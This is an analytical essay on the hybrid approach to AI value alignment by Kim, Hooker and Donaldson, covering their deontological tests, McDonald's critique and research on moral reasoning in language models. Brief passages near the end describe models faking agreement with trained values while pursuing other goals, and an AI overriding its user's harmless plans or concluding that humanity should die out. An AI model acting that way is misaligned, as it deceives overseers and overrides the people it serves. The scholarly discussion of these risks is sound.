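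A robotic wheelchair by Johnson and Kuipers did better. It observed that pedestrians keep to the right and did the same. The three authors suggest that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people and become a "demon wheelchair". They classify the wheelchair as hybrid because its makers had chosen a setting where people behaved well.

The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, has collected more than 30 million answers to questions about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. One group of researchers used the answers to model how people make moral decisions. Kim and colleagues accept this work because it only describes what people think, though they think "Opinions about a Machine" would be a more accurate name for the site. Another group, Noothigattu and colleagues, treated the answers as votes and looked for the option with the most points.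 An argument from these votes to an ethical conclusion is valid if it includes the premise that the winning option is right. That premise is doubtful, given that delegates in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

Kim and colleagues also classify GenEth as hybrid, because it learns from facts about what thoughtful people believe but gives some people's beliefs more weight than others'. They warn against relying on intuition, partly because they say professional ethicists' intuitions differ little from other people's. Their evidence for this is weak, because the review they cite, by Schwitzgebel and Rust, covers how well ethicists' behavior fits their beliefs and does not directly address their intuitions. Hooker and Kim acknowledge the review's focus in a footnote to their own paper, but the papers with Donaldson omit this caveat.

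The distrust of intuition seems to have come from Hooker and Kim. Donaldson and Walsh had hoped their theory would fit "deep, widely held intuitions about values". Reflective equilibrium, the method Donaldson favored in 2019, also relies partly on intuitions.

### Whether machines ought to have our values

Kim and colleagues reject an obvious way around the is-ought gap, which is to add the normative premise "machines ought to have our values". They concede that, given this premise, facts about our values logically yield conclusions about what machines ought to do. But they argue that most people cheat a little, so machines that copied them would do harm. They also argue that the premise is self-defeating, because even human beings do not want to have the values they observe in one another.

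Both replies work against the view that machines should copy human behavior. They are weaker if "our values" means what people care about on reflection. Someone who pads an expense claim may still value honesty and feel ashamed of the claim. People's disapproval of each other's conduct is also evidence of their values, and a machine could learn from it. The point about self-defeat therefore suggests that designers should observe more than behavior, but it does not rule out learning values from observation.

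The next paper gives a better reply. Whole societies have practiced and condoned slavery, so people's considered values can be wrong too. Designers who keep a machine away from values they think are bad are relying on principles of their own, and they ought to state and defend them. That is a good argument, but it is an ordinary ethical argument about which values a machine should have. Once a designer has stated the extra premise, the is-ought gap no longer counts against the design.

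### The 2019 revision

In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker dropped the words "mimetic" and "anchored" and began with two meanings of "values". The word can refer to what people see as desirable, which researchers can find out by observation, or to ethical principles, which they think nobody can establish by observation alone. The earlier paper had worked out only one ethical test in logical notation, which concerned everyone acting on the same reasons. The new paper added tests for maximizing utility and respecting autonomy.

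Kim and colleagues also compared their proposal with earlier hybrids. In 2005 Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach had suggested combining a top-down approach, in which designers install principles in a machine, with a bottom-up approach, in which the machine learns from experience. Kim and colleagues replied that this is a theory of how to teach ethics, while theirs is about how to justify it. Allen and his co-authors thought, for instance, that a machine might learn ethics through simulated evolution, but a norm isn't valid just because it evolved. Trainers could instead reward behavior they already know to be right, as parents do, but then the justification comes from what the trainers already know. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that the teaching would fail, since a child who learned honesty through rewards can still be honest.

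Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz had proposed in 2017 that ethical rules should limit what a machine learns from observation. Kim and colleagues object that the same problem arises within those limits. If the machine learns ethical norms there, it commits the fallacy, and if it learns only facts, it cannot derive from them what it ought to do. They seem to dismiss the second option too quickly. A household robot might have firm rules against harm and deception and learn from observation only how its owner likes the furniture arranged. It would also need a principle that it should satisfy harmless preferences, but that is easy to defend.

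In the proposal by Donaldson and his co-authors, an ethical principle sets a condition that an action must meet, and observation helps to determine whether the action meets it. By this standard, several of their earlier assessments had been generous. They no longer called the wheelchair a hybrid, because although its designers had applied ethics in choosing what it would observe, the wheelchair itself did not combine principles with facts.

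Kim and colleagues also changed their minds about the Moral Machine. In 2018 they had accepted that the voting model aimed at an intrinsic value, the greatest overall utility. They later pointed out that "utility" in such models measures only what people prefer, which may reflect prejudice, whereas utilitarian philosophers mean something good in itself, such as happiness. The website's designers had left race out of its scenarios. Kim and colleagues thought that this made the results poor anthropology, because racial bias is part of many cultures. They also thought that leaving race out did not make the results ethical, because nobody had assessed whether the other preferences were ethical.

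GenEth became "one of the better attempts" to avoid the fallacy, but they found problems with it on either of two readings. If the Andersons assume that experts usually have correct intuitions, checking this requires independent knowledge of the correct principles, which a designer could then use directly. If the Andersons instead follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that careful people can perceive right and wrong as non-natural properties of actions, there is no fallacy, but such properties are mysterious and thoughtful experts still disagree. The first objection is weaker than it seems, since people often trust experts whose conclusions they cannot check in full.

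### Androids and corporations

Also in 2019, Donaldson wrote alone about robots, though mainly to settle a question about corporations. In *Androids and Corporations*, he argues that corporations are artifacts, things that people make for a purpose, and that their rights should suit that purpose. Giving a corporation a right to social security would be like making a fork with a chain for a handle. Because corporations also make decisions, he thinks they have more in common with a complex AI system than with a snow shovel.

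Donaldson imagines a robot that directs traffic in New York. It might have something like a right not to be hit by cars, because it could not do its job otherwise. It would have no right to vote or attend a church, even if it could do both, because directing traffic requires neither. In the same way, companies need rights to own property, make contracts and act as trustees of other people's money in order to produce and trade. Donaldson denies that businesses in general need religious freedom or political expression. The US Supreme Court had recognized the first in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) and the second in *Citizens United* (2010). A newspaper company is an awkward case for him, since political expression is arguably part of its purpose.

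The argument also depends on the assumption that an artifact has no interests apart from its function. That is plausible for the kind of traffic robot he describes, but if a machine could suffer, its purpose would hardly determine how people may treat it.

Donaldson makes two claims about robots that are hard to reconcile. He writes that if a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, people hold the designers responsible and not the car. Later he says that every "decision-making entity" must respect genuine rights, and that "Corporations and robots are no exception". It is odd to give robots a duty if nobody can blame them for breaking it. One could read the duty as a standard for designers, who must build robots that do not violate rights. That reading would agree with Hooker and Kim, for whom the programmer is the agent.

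If a robot's duties are really its designers' duties, a critic could say by the same reasoning that a company's duties are really its managers' duties, which Donaldson had denied since 1982. He could answer that companies can use moral reasons and change their own policies, while present-day robots cannot. But then a robot that could do both would seem to qualify as a moral agent too, and he does not say whether he would accept that. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, come closer to accepting it. They argue that ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy, so a fully autonomous machine would be bound by ethics.

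Donaldson later returned to writing about companies. In *How Values Ground Value Creation*, Donaldson (2021) proposed a framework in which management researchers look for reasons instead of causes and justifications instead of descriptions, and intrinsic values make the reasoning legitimate. In slides from that December, Donaldson (2021) used the argument from "Androids and Corporations" to show that companies and individuals have different responsibilities for human rights. The Wharton School lists no publication of his on AI after the 2021 paper with Kim and Hooker. Kim continued to work on AI, and in 2023 ExpertFile's *Tae Wan Kim* noted press coverage of his Confucian argument against giving rights to robots.

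## The 2021 proposal for AI value alignment and its critics

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson gave the most developed version of hybrid alignment in *Taking Principles Seriously*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in February 2021. The paper describes four steps designers can use to check the rules in an AI system against ethical principles.

1. A designer writes the rule as an action plan, which includes the reasons for an action as well as the action itself.
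2. The designer applies an ethical principle to the plan.
3. The result is a test proposition, a statement that must be true if the plan is to be ethical.
4. Observation, possibly with the help of machine learning, shows whether the statement is true.

People's habits and opinions can affect whether a plan passes, because they are among the facts that matter in the fourth step.

### The generalization principle

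The generalization principle, which derives from Kant, is the test that Hooker and Kim had used in 2018: an agent must be able to believe that the reasons for an action would still hold if everyone who had them acted on them. If agent *a* plans to take action *A* for reasons *C*, the plan passes when this formula is true:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

- C(a) means that the reasons apply to *a*, and A(a) means that *a* takes the action.
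- C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) is the action plan of an agent *x*, who regards the reasons as justifying the action. The arrow does not stand for logical implication.
- ∀x means "for every agent *x*", and ∧ means "and".
- P means that everything in the outer brackets could physically be true at the same time.
- ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe what follows.

Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because they want an item on display and can get away with taking it. The test proposition is that the thief can rationally believe both reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons stole. Kim and colleagues consider this false because shops would install security to stop the thefts, so the thief could no longer get away with it. A researcher could check by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.

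The second example is an ambulance that uses its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner. The agent is the driver, or the software designer if the ambulance drives itself. If every ambulance did this on every trip, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, which would then no longer save time. Evidence that most drivers would ignore them counts against the plan. The plan would presumably pass if it also limited their use to emergencies, since drivers already make way for ambulances then.

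The plan must include only the most general reasons the agent takes to justify the action. Otherwise the thief's plan could specify one shop on one Tuesday, and hardly anyone else would share it. In both examples the evidence concerns a hypothetical world, so the fourth step is partly prediction. Donaldson's 1989 algorithm had the same difficulty when it relied on what people in a rich country would accept if they were poor.

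### Utility and autonomy

Under the utility principle, an agent must be able to believe that an action will produce at least as much total expected utility as any other available action that passes the other two tests. Utility here is an intrinsic value such as happiness.

Kim and colleagues apply this to a driver who joins a main road without waiting for a gap. In some countries, other drivers expect this and make room. Where drivers consider it unacceptable, nobody expects it and it could cause an accident, so waiting has the higher expected utility and the plan fails. A survey could show whether drivers in a given country accept the move. Other drivers' disapproval matters because it makes the move dangerous, but it does not by itself make the move wrong.

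The autonomy principle forbids a plan that the agent must believe is incompatible with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person gives informed consent. Two plans are compatible if the agent can believe either that both actions are possible together or that the reasons for them cannot both apply. For example, a woman plans to cross the street to a bus stop if no cars are coming. A man sees a car she has not noticed and pulls her back. She cannot cross while he is holding her, but their plans are compatible because hers applies only when no car is coming and his only when one is. He therefore coerces her without violating her autonomy.

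Kim and colleagues argue that people who thwart others' plans contradict themselves, because they must accept that others could have the same reasons to thwart theirs and would then be deciding not to do what they have decided to do. This doesn't seem to follow, because a chess player can accept that her opponent has equally good reasons to win without deciding to lose.

### Braking and risk

In the paper's hardest example, a pedestrian runs in front of a moving car while another driver follows closely behind. Braking could cause a crash, and not braking would kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Kim and colleagues find that braking passes the autonomy test because the driver behind might escape injury, "even if this is improbable". Not braking fails because the driver cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian will be unharmed. Since braking is the only option left, the driver should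 brake without needing to calculate utility.

Most people would agree that the driver should brake, but the test depends only on whether braking could be harmless, not on how likely that is. The result would be the same if a full minibus were behind and a fatal crash were 99% likely. By this standard, overtaking on a blind bend also respects everyone's autonomy, because the road might be clear. The utility principle would usually forbid overtaking there. But that principle allows enough small benefits to outweigh a grave risk to one person, and Hooker and Kim had criticized GenEth in 2018 for letting benefits outweigh autonomy in this way.

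Kim and colleagues also don't apply the standard consistently. The pedestrian might leap clear at the last moment, so not braking could be harmless, though that is improbable. A thief might also get away with stealing a watch from a shop full of cameras. If a remote possibility is enough to pass the test, both plans seem to pass.

They could require a minimum probability of harm instead, but that has problems too. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, cites the 2021 paper among attempts to give AI systems deontological rules, and he discusses how absolute prohibitions should deal with risk. Prohibiting every act that might cause serious harm would prohibit almost everything. Any higher threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and it gives no reason to prefer the less harmful of two prohibited acts. If a crash behind the braking car were certain, for example, both plans would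 fail the autonomy test, and the utility test could not be used to choose between them because it compares only plans that have passed.

In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Kim and colleagues discuss a related case in which someone throws a bomb into a crowd and is certain to hurt somebody, but not any particular person. They condemn this under a principle of "joint autonomy", which applies to the plans of several people taken together. This principle covers uncertainty about who will be hurt, but not about whether anyone will be.

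### What the authors left open

Kim and colleagues present their three principles as necessary conditions, so a plan that fails any of them is unethical, but one that passes all three is not necessarily ethical. They argue that deontology suits hybrid alignment but do not try to show that it is better than other theories. They built no system and ran no experiments, and they borrowed logical notation without defining a complete logic.

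The proposal's most restrictive limit is that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions must be rule-based, because it has to consist of action plans. Donaldson and his co-authors defend this limit by noting that an ordinary car already runs on more than 100,000 lines of code, and that engineers can derive rules that approximate what a machine-learning system does. They also compare machine learning to "System 1", psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking, and argue that moral reasoning needs slower thinking with rules. For example, someone who understands that Jane should not lie to Mary can also understand that Mary should not lie to Jane.

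Their evidence against relying on ethicists' intuitions is better than in the earlier papers. It now includes experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who tested philosophers' moral judgments directly and found that the order in which the cases were presented affected those judgments.

### McDonald's critique

Fritz McDonald, a philosopher at Oakland University in Michigan, argues in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022) that the three principles forbid some innocent actions and allow some wrong ones, and that machines may be unable to apply them.

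His example of an innocent action is taking the last slice of brie at a party when two guests want it. The guest who reaches the table first thwarts the other's plan but does nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues can answer this as they answer the bus case. Guests normally plan to take the slice if they get there first, and only one can get there first, so the reasons for their plans never apply at the same time. However, this answer depends on how the plans are worded. Kim and colleagues accept this about coercion in general, but it means that a machine would have to guess other people's plans.

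McDonald also thinks the utility principle demands too much. If he tells his car to take him to the store for brie, he does not want it to reply that he could do more good elsewhere. The formula he quotes compares an action with every alternative, but the 2021 formula compares it only with alternatives that pass the other two tests. That restriction seems to protect his trip, since taking him to volunteer at a soup kitchen would thwart his plan.

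But the autonomy principle protects only ethical plans, and Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical if it fails the utility test. Buying brie is rarely the most useful thing a person could do, so the principle would not stop the car from overriding him, which is worse than the lecture McDonald imagined. One fix would be to protect plans whether or not they maximize utility. Self-defense would still be permissible, because an attacker's plan interferes with the victim's.

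The problem also bears on safety. D'Alessandro argues that an AI system could follow a respectable moral theory and still be dangerous. In his main example, a system that gives much more weight to avoiding harm than to doing good might conclude that humanity should die out, because every new life involves some suffering. Kim and colleagues do not weight harms this way, so the example does not apply directly to their proposal. But a system that estimated utility better than people do might judge almost all human plans unethical, and the autonomy principle would then protect very little.

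McDonald's other two cases concern plans that pass all three tests but seem wrong. In "Lock", people buy self-driving cars under a contract that keeps them locked in unless they are going to do whatever benefits the most people. McDonald assumes that the contract maximizes utility because it aims to, but the utility test concerns results, and locking people in cars would probably do more harm than good. Still, a similar contract might have better results, and the buyers' informed consent would satisfy the autonomy principle. For the same reason, the three principles do not clearly forbid people to sell themselves into slavery.

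In "Veer", everyone agrees that when a crash is unavoidable, a car may save its passengers by swerving into a pedestrian, or into a group with fewer people than the car. Real pedestrians include children and others who have not agreed to this, so an actual policy of this kind would violate their autonomy. If everyone did consent, the three principles would seem to allow it. McDonald objects that the policy treats bystanders as a mere means to saving the passengers. The objection is doubtful, because the car does not use the bystanders and the passengers would be just as safe if the street were empty.

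Kim and colleagues can reply to both cases that they never claimed their principles were sufficient. McDonald goes further than the paper by reading the principles as a definition of what is permissible. But a designer has to decide what a car may do, and necessary conditions alone are not enough to decide that.

McDonald would add Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating anyone, including oneself, merely as a means. Kim and colleagues trace their autonomy principle to this formula, but in their version consent removes the objection. McDonald doubts that a machine could apply the full formula, because philosophers disagree about what a person is. Harry Frankfurt's definition depends on having desires about one's own desires, while Peter Singer would count some animals as persons and exclude some human beings. If what counts as a person is partly an ethical question, observation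 alone cannot settle it, and the paper's division between principles and facts is less clear than it appears. Designers could have the machine treat every human being as a person, which would be enough for driving. But the machine would still need to distinguish treating people as a means from treating them merely as a means, which is harder to reduce to observation.

Some of McDonald's objections are weaker against the three principles taken together. He points out that the generalization test does not forbid selfishness, because a world where nobody helps anyone is possible. The utility test, however, usually would forbid it. He also says that constraints cannot determine what a machine must do. They can if they rule out every alternative, which is how Kim and colleagues conclude that the driver must brake.

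### Hooker on exceptions

McDonald takes another objection from the philosopher Thomas Powers. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Powers suggested that a machine could test rules for consistency using additional "buttressing" rules. McDonald, citing Powers's later work, argues that such rules have exceptions, which ordinary logic handles badly.

Hooker answered a similar objection, without mentioning McDonald, in "Declarative Ethics for AI Systems", a short position paper in Nerode and Liu's workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024). Hooker argues that the generalization test already allows for context because it judges an action together with its reasons. "Break a promise when it is inconvenient" and "break a promise when a life depends on it" are different plans, so one can fail the test while the other passes. This works for circumstances that a designer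 thinks of, but the test does not help anyone identify those circumstances.

### Moral reasoning in language models

McDonald doubted that machines could apply the principles. A machine would have to judge what it is rational to believe, understand why people act, and imagine a world in which everyone followed the same plan. He thought this might require a general intelligence that AI systems did not have.

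A self-driving car would not need all these abilities under the 2021 proposal, because the test propositions can stay outside its rule base. In Hooker's 2024 paper, a separate system evaluates them offline. Something still has to interpret the plans and work out their consequences, and language models have become much better at this since 2022.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Three leading models scored between 68% and 72% when they wrote ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar then asked the models to list the points themselves, as the philosophers had done, and their lists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, although their ordinary answers scored below 60%. It therefore seems fairly easy for language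 models to recognize what matters morally, but harder for them to work it into a good answer.

Sanwoolu (2025) tried something closer to the generalization test. He described to Google's Gemini a man named Harry who baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to identify the rule behind Harry's action and test it as Kant would. Gemini's first answer was that Harry was willing to waste energy, a rule it rejected because universal waste would exhaust resources. When asked for other possible rules, it suggested that Harry could not afford a better oven, and its answer described this as a harder case. Sanwoolu criticizes Gemini's reasoning for relying on bad consequences, where Kant would look for a contradiction in what Harry wills. One conversation is little evidence, but it shows a model doing what McDonald thought might need "very significant advances". It also shows how much the verdict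 depends on Harry's reasons, which Gemini had to guess.

Reliability is a more serious concern now. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, reports that scores on one test of moral reasoning fell substantially when researchers changed the language or the prompt. A model with this weakness could approve a plan in one wording and reject it in another, even though the reasons were the same.

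### Written principles for today's models

Most language models do not meet the requirement that ethical decisions be rule-based. Some developers instead write principles in ordinary language and train a model to follow them. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes a method in which the principles form a written "constitution" and training includes rounds of critique and revision that penalize behavior contrary to it. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) lists examples of such principles, including helping users with legal but risky choices that mainly affect themselves, without lecturing them repeatedly, and preferring reversible outcomes to irreversible ones of similar severity.

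With a constitution, as in hybrid alignment, people choose the principles rather than leaving the machine to infer them from what others do. But Kim and colleagues would test each rule separately and reject those that fail, whereas a constitution influences a model's behavior in general, and the model must apply it case by case. The constitution works better for some of the examples above. A model that respects people's own choices would take McDonald to the store, and a preference for reversible outcomes gives at least some guidance about risk.

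However, rules are easier to inspect. *Against Coercion* warns that models have an incentive to fake agreement with the values they are trained on while pursuing other goals. A designer can read an action plan and see what the system will do when the plan's conditions apply, though recognizing those conditions may still depend on machine learning.

Neither approach settles who should choose the principles. In an article discussed in MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that constitutional AI, crowdsourcing, and training on human feedback all lack sufficient justification and political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree about morality. Their criticism also applies to the 2021 proposal. Kim and colleagues chose not to defend deontology there, so the paper gives people who reject the utility principle little reason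 to accept a car that follows it.
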